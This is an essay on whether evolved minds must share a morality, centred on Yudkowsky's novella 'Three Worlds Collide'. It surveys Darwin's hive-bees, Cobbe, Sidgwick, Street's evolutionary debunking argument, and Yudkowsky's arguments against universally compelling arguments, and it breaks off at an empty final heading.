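# "Three Worlds Collide" and the Argument That Evolved Minds Need Not Share a Morality

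## The question of moral convergence and the story in outline

Moral convergence is the idea that intelligent beings who start out with different values would come to agree about right and wrong if they learned enough and thought for long enough. Most discussions of it concern human cultures, whose members share a biology. Two species that evolved separately make a harder case. They would presumably agree that seven is a prime number, but it is much less clear that they would agree about whether a parent may kill a child. In *Would all possible intelligent species tend towards the same moral and ethical...*, a member of the public put the question of convergence to the philosopher Sean Greenberg and also raised the opposite possibility, that species with very different bodies, brains and ways of mating would hold equally different moral views.

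Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explores whether evolved minds must share a morality in his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). The novella introduces the Babyeaters, a peaceful and scientifically advanced alien species that eats most of its own children and regards doing so as the core of goodness.

### Moral facts and the values of a mind

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" reports a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and it is true if it gets the fact right. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which defines the view more loosely. Under that definition, a realist need only hold that moral claims report facts and that some of them are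 true, though some accounts also require independence from human thought. The stricter definition suits a question about aliens better, because nobody would expect another species to discover a moral truth that held only because of human attitudes.

Moral anti-realism is the denial of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three forms of it and gives an example of each. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths. On A. J. Ayer's account, a person who says that stealing money is wrong is doing something close to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, and a tone is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that moral judgments are attempts to state truths but are never true, much as an atheist thinks that every claim about what God wants is untrue. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts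 but think that these facts depend on minds, as the price of a diamond does. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes about it, but it is worth a thousand dollars only because people treat it as worth that much.

Relativism is different from anti-realism. A relativist holds that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group. Someone who thinks that different castes have different duties is a relativist, but can also be a realist if they think the universe is objectively arranged that way. Similarly, "Eating children is right for them and wrong for us" is a relativist claim about species, and it doesn't settle whether moral realism is true.

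The other two terms concern what a mind wants. A terminal value is something a mind wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper wants the car keys to get into the car, and the car to reach the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to get the keys or drive, because the chocolate was the only thing the shopper wanted for its own sake.

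A value is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after learning more and thinking longer. A gentleman of 1800 might be willing to fight a duel over an insult, but lose the wish to do so if he thought hard about what duels achieve. His attachment to duelling would then be unstable. His love for his daughter would be stable if it would survive any amount of thought. A stable value is not necessarily a good one, and one of the disputed questions is whether a monstrous value could be stable.

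### Four claims about convergence

Moral realism is a claim about what is true, while convergence is a prediction about what minds will come to believe or do, and a person can accept either without the other. If moral facts do not depend on anyone's mind, then everyone could be mistaken about them, so a realist may think that whole species will never discover the moral truth. An anti-realist may still expect wide agreement because the minds happen to be built alike. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity is likely to steer towards a very good future, suggests that readers who find the idea of moral realism confused could instead ask whether aliens and AIs would reach the same ethical views as humans under the right conditions, or whether only beings that start close together, as humans do, would converge.

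People use "convergence" to mean several different claims, and often switch between them. The most modest is convergence of belief, the claim that sufficiently intelligent and informed minds would come to hold the same moral beliefs. If it is true, a Babyeater who studied long enough would conclude that eating children is wrong (or a human would conclude that it is right).

Convergence of motivation is the stronger claim that such minds would also act on those beliefs. How much stronger it is depends on an old dispute about moral judgment. Internalists hold that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, so a person who comes to believe stealing is wrong becomes, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. Externalists deny that this link is necessary. If they are right, two species could agree on every moral proposition without changing how they behave. Forethought gives the human example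 of someone who comes to believe in an obligation to give to charity and still does not give. Even if internalists are right, someone who suspects that acting on a moral truth would require sacrifice may prefer not to learn it.

Philosophers distinguish wanting to do good *de re* from wanting to do good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that doing so is best. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, her motive is *de re*, because she cares about the poor and the goodness of helping them is incidental. If she would switch, her motive is at least partly *de dicto*, because she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. The convergence that Forethought's essay examines depends on *de dicto* motives, since moral discoveries can redirect only people who have them. The essay also notes that people today seldom behave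 as if they were ignorant of moral facts and keen to find them out.

The remaining two claims are about why minds would converge. One is that reason requires it. Greenberg links this idea with Immanuel Kant in an answer to the question about other species on the website AskPhilosophers. If moral judgments reflect standards that bind every possible rational being, then any rational species that evolved would have to share them. Its ancestry and anatomy would be as irrelevant to morality as they are to arithmetic. If moral judgments instead reflect norms internal to a culture, or the ways its members deal with one another, they might well differ between species. Greenberg imagines a culture in which it is always wrong to show signs of pain.

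The other explanation is that similar selection pressures act everywhere. Flight evolved separately in several animal lineages, and perhaps rules against betrayal evolve repeatedly in the same way. Any species that lives in groups has to deal with cheats and raise enough young to adulthood. This explanation requires no moral facts, so an anti-realist can accept it. But selection would produce agreement only as far as the pressures were alike, whereas a demand of reason would have no such limit.

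Some agreement involves none of these. Minds with different terminal values often want the same means, such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought therefore considers the present consensus in favour of health and wealth weak evidence of a consensus about ends. Power can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their beliefs moved towards those of their neighbours, but this does not show that reason leads everyone to monogamy.

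### The story

Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* in eight daily parts on Overcoming Bias, a blog about self-deception, from 30 January to 6 February 2009. These dates come from the notices for *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* and *Epilogue* that members of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded soon afterwards, posted when they re-ran the story in 2013.

The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, opens in a far future that Yudkowsky labels an impossible outcome, in which artificial intelligence never worked but humanity survived and learned to travel faster than light. A human research ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, goes to investigate a nova and finds an alien ship already there. The aliens transmit an enormous archive of their texts and recordings, followed by a short greeting. A translation program, whose output includes a reliability estimate of 70 per cent,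 translates part of the greeting as an inference that the humans eat babies because they have not attacked. The crew laugh, but after a day of reading the archive they learn that the aliens do eat their own children. The children are old enough to talk and plead as they are eaten, and only about one in a hundred survives this "winnowing". The Babyeaters love their children, and they have had the technology to limit births but have declined to use it. One officer asks whether the humans could convince them that they are wrong. The Ship's Confessor, who guards the crew's sanity, does not believe that it works that way.

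While the crew debate what to do, a second alien species arrives, the Super Happy People, who have abolished pain among themselves and intend to abolish it everywhere else. Yudkowsky wrote two endings for *Three Worlds Collide*, "Normal Ending: Last Tears" and "True Ending: Sacrificial Fire". In the normal ending, humanity accepts the Super Happy People's terms, which include changes to human nature. In the true ending, the crew destroy a colony's star, killing billions of people, to cut the route to the other human worlds.

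### "Naturalistic metaethics"

In a short introduction, Yudkowsky says he wrote the story "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics" and other issues of rational conduct, and that it was both widely popular and widely criticised. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, rather than which acts are right. The introduction does not list the points, and the omission has puzzled readers. One of them, in *What do the baby eaters tell us about ethics*, reported reading an encyclopedia entry on moral naturalism and still being unable to work out what the story's mind-independent moral facts were supposed to be.

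Part of the trouble is the word "naturalist." A moral naturalist believes that moral facts exist and fit within the scientific picture of the world, and can be either a realist or an anti-realist about morality. A utilitarian who identifies moral obligation with the production of happiness is a naturalist, because happiness is not scientifically mysterious. Someone who identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of is also a naturalist, but is an anti-realist by the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because approval depends on minds. A reader who knows only that Yudkowsky is a naturalist can therefore infer that he places morality inside the natural world, but not whether he thinks the Babyeaters are mistaken about anything.

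### An alien in place of a machine

People who doubt moral convergence often use a different example, a machine with an arbitrary goal, such as a computer program whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The paperclip machine has its goal because an engineer chose it or made a mistake. It did not evolve or live among others of its kind, and it has nothing like guilt. A defender of convergence could reasonably reply that the machine has a goal but no morality, and so does not disagree with humans about morality.

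That reply is harder to give about a Babyeater. The species' values grew out of a history that runs from early farming through wars of extermination to a lasting peace. Honour and friendship matter in its society. It also has something recognisable as a conscience, since parents love their children and believe that duty requires them to overcome that love. The novelist Peter Watts recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the instalments were still appearing. He called the aliens' civilisation "undeniably moral" and remarked that the crew have a much harder time than one might think saying why eating babies is wrong.

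The choice of example also affects which claim about convergence is being tested. A paperclip machine, if one could exist, would count against the idea that reason leads every mind to the same motives. It would not bear on the claim that selection pressures lead evolved minds to a shared morality, because no selection produced it. The Babyeaters are supposed to be products of natural selection, as humans are, so they bear on both claims, but on the second only if natural selection could produce them. In some of the Babyeaters' own science fiction, wise and benevolent elder aliens explain that no species can evolve sentience and cooperation without eating its young.

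## Darwin's hive-bees and other imagined species, 1871 to 2006

The idea of an intelligent species with a horrifying conscience is much older than the Babyeaters. Charles Darwin described such a species in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in the chapter where he tries to explain how humans acquired a moral sense.

Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as a human's. Social animals enjoy company, feel some sympathy for members of their own group and help them. Suppose one of them deserts a companion to eat. Its hunger soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, but its social instinct persists, so when it looks back it is dissatisfied that a lasting impulse gave way to a brief one. Darwin thought this dissatisfaction was the root of conscience. Language would then allow the group to tell each member how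 to behave, and habit would strengthen both the social instinct and obedience to the group.

Darwin himself pointed out that none of this settles what the conscience will approve of. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These details come from real hives, where workers kill the drones and queens kill the daughters who would become rival queens. Later in the chapter, he suggested that natural selection produced this hatred between close relatives because it served the community.

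Darwin used the bees to argue that an animal could have a conscience without having a human one. He noted that various animals have a sense of beauty, though they admire very different things, and that a sense of right and wrong might vary in the same way. The bee would still feel torn between impulses, and an "inward monitor" would still tell it afterwards that it should have followed the other one. Darwin therefore expected clever social species all to develop a sense of duty, but not to agree on what their duties were. The chapter is not quite consistent on this. Near its end he writes that the social instincts, with the help of intellect and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule", and it is hard to see how the bees' instincts would lead to that rule.

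### Cobbe's alarm

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, knew Darwin and had received advance sheets of his book. She reviewed it in the spring of 1871 in "Darwinism in Morals", which Alison Stone reprints in the collection *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). Cobbe believed in a necessary moral law, common to all free agents in the universe, which humans know through conscience. If Darwin was right, she wrote, the human idea of justice "may mean nothing to any other intelligent being in the universe", and better-informed people on Mars might smile at it in derision.

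She called Darwin's doctrines the most dangerous to appear in well over a century. People had found it hard enough to resist temptation when they believed the moral law was eternal. She thought that coming to see it as a set of convenient rules that heredity had woven into their brains would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In a recollection of 1883, a year after Darwin's death, she repeated the judgment and said she was far from retracting it.

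That is a prediction about what would happen if people believed Darwin, and it has no bearing on whether he was right. Cobbe knew this, and said that if science showed good cause for the theory, people would have to face the consequences frankly. The journalist John Morley was less patient with this kind of objection, and wrote to Darwin that April about critics who used "fantastically imagined consequences" to test a scientific hypothesis.

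Cobbe also had a better, philosophical reply. She distinguished moral principles from their application. In geometry, a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but somebody has to measure a field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, benevolence might be a fixed principle while the acts it requires vary with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no crime of murder. Cobbe would have had no quarrel with Darwin if he had meant only this, but the workers' killing of the drones seemed to her to reverse the principle itself. She had thought of conscience as a compass that wavers but normally points to one pole, whereas Darwin's could point in any direction and be equally trustworthy.

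Anyone who offers an alien morality as evidence against convergence has to distinguish different principles from the same principles applied in different circumstances. A species that killed some of its infants might share human principles entirely if it did so to save the rest from starving, but not if it thought the killing good in itself.

Cobbe then argued from history that nobody had ever seen such a reversal. Many peoples had killed old parents and infant girls for thousands of years because they found it useful, she wrote, but they had never come to regard it as a moral obligation. Her evidence was thin, and three years later she published something close to a counterexample. Her 1874 essay on sympathy, in the same collection, repeats a report from Fiji in which a young man invites a visitor to his mother's funeral. The mother walks in the procession, apparently cheerful. The son explains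 that he and his brothers "ought to put her to death" because she has lived long enough, and they strangle her. The same essay mentions an ancient claim that the Sardinians clubbed their fathers to death as an honourable release from the distresses of age.

Both stories are second-hand, and the Fijian one comes from a period when Europeans were quick to believe such things. If they are accurate, people have sometimes treated killing a parent as a duty. Even then, the stories don't give Darwin a human example of a reversed principle, because a son who thinks he is sparing his father a miserable old age is trying to be kind.

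### Darwin's answer and Sidgwick's superior bee

Darwin first answered Cobbe through his wife, Emma, who wrote to Cobbe on 14 April 1871 that in his view the principle of acting for the good of others in the community would still hold "sovereign sway" among the intelligent bees. He made the same point that day in a letter to Morley, who had reviewed the book favourably and taken the bees as support for the idea that conscience rests on social feeling. Darwin was in effect accepting Cobbe's distinction and claiming that the bees were a harmless case, since they had the same principle as humans and applied it to a different way of life.

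This is less reassuring than Darwin hoped, because the drones are members of the community too. A hive may do better as a whole because the workers kill them, but the drones do not, so "the good of the community" cannot mean the good of everyone in it. Cobbe's benevolence was love of one's neighbour, which is owed to individuals. Almost any two social species will appear to agree on a principle if it is vague enough. A human and a bee could both sincerely endorse acting for the good of the community and still disagree about whether an individual may be sacrificed for it, which looks like a disagreement of principle.

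Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, joined the dispute in June 1872 with a review of Cobbe's collected essays in the *Academy*. According to Stone, Sidgwick thought that Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin, and that Darwin meant only that different circumstances call for different ways of advancing the general happiness. Sidgwick also remarked that a superior bee, "we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution" of its population problem.

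Sidgwick's remark is already a convergence claim. He was confident that a superior bee, presumably a cleverer or more reflective one, would move towards the human view of killing one's relatives. He said it would aspire to the milder solution, so he was predicting a change in its motives as well as its beliefs.

Sidgwick's remark is plausible if the bee kills only to keep numbers down. A bee that cared even slightly about its brothers would then prefer another method as soon as it knew of one, and could switch without changing any of its terminal values. But Darwin's bee thinks the killing is a sacred duty. If it values the killing for its own sake, a painless method of population control would not interest it. The Babyeaters are in this position, since they could limit births and have declined to. Applying Sidgwick's conclusion to such a bee assumes that intelligence can alter a terminal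 value, and he gave no argument for this in the sentence Darwin quoted.

Darwin replied in a note to the second edition of *Descent of Man* (1874), the text that the Secular Web reproduces. He doubted that a superior bee's solution would be milder. Judging from the habits of "many or most savages", he wrote, humans solve the problem by female infanticide, polyandry and promiscuous intercourse. In the same note he told Cobbe that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community, and he hoped that few people held their belief in the permanence of virtue on "so weak a tenure" as hers. According to Stone's commentary, Darwin agreed with Sidgwick against Cobbe. The two men did agree that the bees posed no threat to morality, but they disagreed about what a superior bee would do.

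Darwin's evidence doesn't test Sidgwick's claim very well. Only one of the three practices involves killing anyone. Sidgwick was also talking about what an unusually reflective creature would come to want, and the customs of people with few alternatives can't show that. *The Descent of Man* contains some evidence in Sidgwick's favour. Darwin lists human sacrifice and trial by poison or fire among the terrible customs of the past, and says that remembering them shows how much humanity owes to science and the improvement of reason.

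However, those customs depended on false beliefs about gods and spirits, and people who lose the beliefs have no further reason to keep the customs. The bee has made no factual mistake about its brothers, and the exchange between Darwin and Sidgwick does not show whether more knowledge would change a value that doesn't depend on an error.

### Ruse and Wilson

Cobbe wrote that on Darwin's theory right and wrong would have no existence "outside of our own poor little minds", and she treated this as a reason to reject the theory. Darwin himself never argued from the bees that there are no moral truths. In the 1980s the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse and the entomologist E. O. Wilson defended much the same conclusion.

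In "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" (1985), Ruse considered whether intelligent beings that evolved elsewhere would share human morality. In "Moral Philosophy as Applied Science" (1986), he and Wilson wrote that it is easy to conceive of an intelligent species whose members consider it highly moral to commit cannibalism, incest and parricide, to love darkness and decay, and to eat one another's faeces. Various animals do some of these things to survive. Ruse and Wilson argued that if humans had descended from different stock, they might do the same and feel certain that they were right. They concluded that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species.

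An imagined species with a different morality does not by itself show that morality is not objective. Two species might also disagree about the age of the universe, and at least one of them would be wrong. Ruse and Wilson therefore needed the further argument that objective morality is redundant. Natural selection gave humans a sense of binding obligation because that sense made them cooperate. People would have it whether or not any objective obligations existed, so it is not evidence that such obligations exist.

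Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. It holds that our moral beliefs are unreliable guides to objective truth because natural selection shaped them for reasons other than their truth. An obvious reply is that selection might have favoured true moral beliefs, as it presumably favoured true beliefs about physical dangers such as cliffs. Sharon Street, an American philosopher, made answering this reply central to her version of the argument.

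### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value in general, including moral realism. The realists she opposes hold that value is independent even of the attitudes we would have after reflection. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. She says that the evolutionary details are speculative and that her argument depends on their being roughly right.

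Street's evidence is the pattern of human values. People nearly everywhere think that their own survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their children than to strangers and that they should repay a kindness. They could logically have held the reverse, for example that someone's kindness is a reason to harm them. Biologists can explain why they don't. A tendency to help relatives can spread because relatives carry many of the same genes, and a tendency to return favours can spread because those who return them go on receiving them. Street adds that chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help their offspring and those who have helped them.

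Street describes selection's influence on people's judgments as indirect, because nobody inherits a fully formed judgment such as "one ought to help those who help you". She thinks selection acted on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, unreflective feelings that something is called for, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young. Humans later acquired language and the ability to question these tendencies, and they sometimes reject them. But Street argues that if the tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgments would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways.

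She imagines how humans might value things if they had evolved more like other animals. If they had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation demanded that they kill offspring that were not their own, and females would not hold it against them and would soon become receptive to their advances. If humans had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel that sex was called for with all kinds of partners in all kinds of circumstances. If they had evolved more like social insects, each might see its own survival as good only to the extent that it served the community.

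Street needs less from her animals than Darwin needed from his bees. She uses them only to show that human values depend on human ancestry, so that a different ancestry would have produced different values. Selection has produced the behaviour of lions, and she imagines adding language and reflection. Her argument doesn't depend on whether a lineage that behaved like lions could have acquired those abilities.

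Street asks the realist how these selective pressures relate to the independent truths about value. The realist can say that there is no relation. If so, selection has pushed human values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, since there are vastly more places it could end up. A realist who gives this answer has to conclude that most human value judgments are probably mistaken, which Street finds too implausible to accept.

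Street denies that moral reflection gives us an independent way to correct the errors that selection introduced into our values. She agrees that centuries of reflection have had a large influence on what people value, but argues that a person has to rely on some value judgments to examine others, and on this horn of the dilemma selection has distorted them all. She compares the process to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

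Alternatively, the realist can say that there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account. Because it is a scientific hypothesis, she compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On this account, value judgments helped our ancestors simply by getting them to respond to circumstances in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true.

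Street argues that the adaptive link account is better in three respects. It is simpler, because it explains the same judgments without assuming any independent truths. It is also clearer, because realists have not explained why noticing independent truths about value would have been useful. Noticing a fire can save an animal from burning to death, but most organisms gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves. Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. Humans strongly tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This makes sense if selection favoured helping relatives and people likely to help in return, whereas the tracking account can explain it only if outsiders really do deserve worse treatment.

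A naturalist realist can reply that animals might well have evolved to notice facts about value, as they notice other natural facts. Street's answer depends on what determines which natural facts are facts about value. We might use "good" for one natural property while another community uses it for a different one. If each community's attitudes determine what its own word refers to, the two communities mean different things by "good" and neither has made a mistake. Street classes this view as anti-realist, and her argument does not apply to it. A genuine realist has to say that at least one of the communities is wrong about what is good, and has to explain how selection could have led anyone to the right answer.

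Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our confidence in many of our value judgments. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, it is no mystery that attitudes shaped by selection are often correct. Realists, including Skarsaune (2011) in *Darwin and moral realism*, have contested both horns of her dilemma. Street returned to the subject in 2009 with a paper about imaginary people whose bizarre values are perfectly coherent.

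The premise about selection limits how strange an evolved morality can be. Street writes that a creature which saw kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own offspring and soon die out. She also lists "infanticide is laudable" among the judgments that humans don't make because making them would have been useless or harmful to reproduction. Her lions fit this limit because the cubs they kill are not their own. A species that praised killing its own young would need some special circumstance in which the killing helped the parents reproduce, as it does for the queens in Darwin's hives.

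Street's account of reflection also gives a reason to doubt Sidgwick's superior bee. If a reflective bee can only test its values against its other values, and all of them come from life in a hive, it might think for a very long time without finding anything wrong with killing its brothers. It could still change its mind if the killing conflicted with another of its values, such as an unexamined affection for its brothers. Someone who thinks, as Kant did, that reason itself imposes moral standards would say that the bee could also test its values against those standards, which would not have come from the hive. Street's brief argument against this is that reflection must always start from some evaluative judgments. She cites the wide agreement among philosophers that ethics can proceed only by testing such judgments against one another and against the non-evaluative facts.

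## Yudkowsky's case against universally persuasive moral arguments, 2008

Street argued that a person has to rely on some value judgments to examine others. Yudkowsky made a similar claim about minds of every kind in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008, about six months before *Three Worlds Collide*. He held that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every possible mind, because an argument's effect depends on how the mind hearing it already works.

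Yudkowsky was writing about artificial intelligence, and he disagreed with two groups. One thought that the builders of an intelligent machine need not give it a morality, because any sufficiently advanced mind would work out the right one. The other, in which he included himself as of 1996, hoped that a machine free of human constraints would arrive at virtues its makers lacked. Most of his reasoning applies to any mind, not just artificial ones, and "Three Worlds Collide" relies on it.

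### Why humans resemble one another

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why members of a sexually reproducing species share their complex adaptations, which are traits, such as wings, that many genes produce together. Suppose gene B helps only animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B is nearly always useless, so selection can spread B only after A has become common. A complex adaptation builds up this way one gene at a time, and by the time it depends on dozens of genes, almost every member of the species has all of them.

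Sexual reproduction prevents a few individuals from having a complex adaptation that the rest of their species lacks. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each is independently present in a tenth of the population, the chance that an animal has all six is one in a million. Even that animal would on average pass only half of them to each of its young. One bird may therefore have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. The only exception Yudkowsky allows is that males and females can differ in complex ways, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

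Human brains are complex adaptations too. People in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions. Yudkowsky compares assuming that another mind will have these emotions to assuming that a room will have oxygen, which nobody checks because nobody has ever been in a room without it.

Some of his readers thought he had exaggerated the uniformity. Selection sometimes favours a trait only while it is rare, so several versions can persist, as they do with blood types. One commenter also pointed out that gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A. Its advantage is a fifth as large, but that may be enough. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's view that minor adaptations can spread quickly through human populations and have powerful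 effects, although they accept that new complex ones have probably not had time to evolve. If these critics are right, humans are somewhat less alike than Yudkowsky thought, but still far more alike than two species need be.

The explanation for what humans have in common depends on their shared gene pool. Human genes have to work with other human genes, but nothing makes them match the genes of a species on another planet. If people in a thousand cultures love their children, that is closer to one observation about a single lineage than to a thousand observations about intelligent beings, so it gives very little reason to expect the same of aliens. It gives no reason to expect the opposite either, since unrelated animals sometimes evolve the same trait, such as flight. The argument predicts that members of a sexually reproducing alien species would be much like one another, so the entire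 species might share a conscience that humans found appalling.

### The space of possible minds

The next day Yudkowsky published *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), in which he asks readers to imagine a map of every mind that could exist. All of humanity is a tiny dot on this map. Larger regions around the dot contain the beings that humans might one day become, and the rest of the map contains minds that have no connection with humans. The idea of a space of possible minds dates back at least to Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Yampolskiy (2014) mentions in *The Universe of Minds*.

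Yudkowsky uses his map of possible minds to warn against claiming that all minds do something, or that none do. Even among only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. In his next post, he suggests that for any argument, there therefore seems to be at least one possible mind that rejects it.

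The number of possible minds does not by itself show that they would differ about morality. There are infinitely many even numbers, and two divides all of them. If reason binds every mind to the same morality, it does so however many possible minds there are. It is also unclear how much of the space of possible designs contains minds. One commenter noted that leading researchers had once expected to find minds among programs built from symbolic logic, a very large space that, in the commenter's opinion, contained none. Yudkowsky therefore needed an independent reason to believe that a mind which resists a given argument could exist.

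### The little grey man

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that no argument would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and its state when it hears an argument causes it to accept or reject that argument. If one system responds to an argument in one way, it should be possible to specify another that responds to the same argument differently.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a transistor that puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the right moment, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, so the mind does not assent. This breaks no law of physics, because the builder put the grey man there. For an argument to persuade every mind, Yudkowsky says, a little blue woman whom nobody had built in would have to appear from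 nowhere and strangle the grey man. He concludes that the power to compel is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

Yudkowsky concludes that for any argument, there is some possible mind it would not persuade. A particular argument could still persuade most minds, or every human.

Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to believe that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the mind's program and overrules the bad parts. He argues that the program is the mind, so there is no separate core to overrule it. Programmers could write a machine that examined its own code and rejected some of it, but they would also have written the part that did the examining. A mind stripped of every assumption would be no more able to reason than a rock, so removing them all could not uncover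 a perfectly impartial philosopher.

The same argument applies to beliefs about facts. Suppose two minds see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. A common rule for predicting the next draw adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, which gives a probability of 5/7 for red. A mind that began with different beliefs about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky has also described minds that think something is less likely to happen again if it has happened often. Their reasoning always fails, but they take those failures as evidence that it will work next time.

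Chris Hallquist wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) after seeing people cite Yudkowsky's post as a decisive refutation of moral realism. He notes that there could be a creationist whom no evidence would persuade that the Earth is old. Nobody concludes from this that the Earth has no particular age. Similarly, a moral realist can accept Yudkowsky's argument in full and still hold that there are facts about right and wrong, even if some minds could never be persuaded of them.

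### Carroll's tortoise

Five days after writing about the grey man, Yudkowsky turned to Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple proof about a triangle. The Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not accept that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, that (C) if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then proposes that if A, B and C are all true then Z must be true, and the list of premises grows without end.

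Achilles' mistake is to keep adding beliefs when the Tortoise already has all the beliefs he needs. The Tortoise never performs the step from "A" and "if A then Z" to "Z", which logicians call *modus ponens*. Yudkowsky calls this kind of step a dynamic, something a mind does rather than believes. A mind must start with some dynamics, or it could never acquire any. Reciting the laws of logic to a rock, for example, would never make it infer anything.

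Yudkowsky then applies this to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It correctly concludes by *modus ponens* that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle. It then does nothing, unless it also has a dynamic that turns what it labels fuzzle into movements. Even believing that minds with such a dynamic are more fuzzle would change nothing, unless the mind was already disposed to rewrite itself into whatever was more fuzzle.

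The Tortoise fails to form a belief, whereas the mind beside the tracks forms the belief but doesn't act on it. If "fuzzle" means "right", Yudkowsky has described a mind that converges with humans in moral belief but not in motivation. An internalist would object that a mind doesn't really think something is right unless the thought moves it at least a little. One reader worried instead that Yudkowsky says nothing about fuzzle things except that a suitable mind does them, which is true of anything a mind decides to do, including things that have nothing to do with morality.

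Every mind has to start somewhere, but another reader pointed out that this does not make every starting place equally good, which is the point that matters most to a realist.

### Rational minds and evolved minds

The grey man is a weak counterexample to moral convergence. One commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* said the view worth attacking was that some arguments would persuade any *sufficiently rational* mind. The commenter doubted that anybody had ever thought an argument could persuade every mind, since people meet irrational minds every day. Another reader did not count the grey man as part of the mind. If a device reset a computer copy of a person whenever the copy heard a certain question, the reader argued, the copy would be a mind and the device would be equipment interfering with it.

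Kant's claim was about rational beings, so the grey man does not refute it. The mind beside the train tracks is a more serious challenge because it makes no logical error. A Kantian can still call it irrational, on the ground that a being which recognises a duty but has no motivation to act on it has failed at practical reasoning. Yudkowsky's argument shows that such a mind is physically possible, but this does not settle whether it is rational.

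A definition of rationality that did not mention morality would help. In the discussion under Hallquist's post, one commenter suggested that a mind is sane if it tends to draw true conclusions from many different kinds of evidence. Such minds would presumably all come to accept modern physics. Someone then asked whether a machine that only wanted paperclips would fail the test because it would miss moral truths. Someone replied that the machine would know what was moral but would not care. If so, teaching the machine every moral belief that humans have would not stop it from making paperclips.

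Phil Goetz, another of Yudkowsky's readers, complained that Yudkowsky was using "mind" for almost any computation. The range of minds is narrower if they have to pursue goals in the real world, look after themselves, or belong to a society whose members evolve and compete for resources. Goetz thought that sufficiently intelligent machines under all these restrictions might differ from one another less than humans do. He offered no evidence for this, but he was right that a possible mind need not be one that could evolve. An animal that refused to apply *modus ponens*, for example, would not live long. Hallquist conceded that his strangest examples would probably never evolve anywhere. He thought it easier to imagine minds that managed well in general but were hopelessly unreasonable about one or two questions.

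The argument from the space of possible minds has no bearing on the idea that similar selection pressures produce similar moralities. To challenge that idea, Yudkowsky needed an example of a mind that natural selection could produce. In August he wrote about how badly people predict what natural selection will do.

### Anthropomorphic optimism

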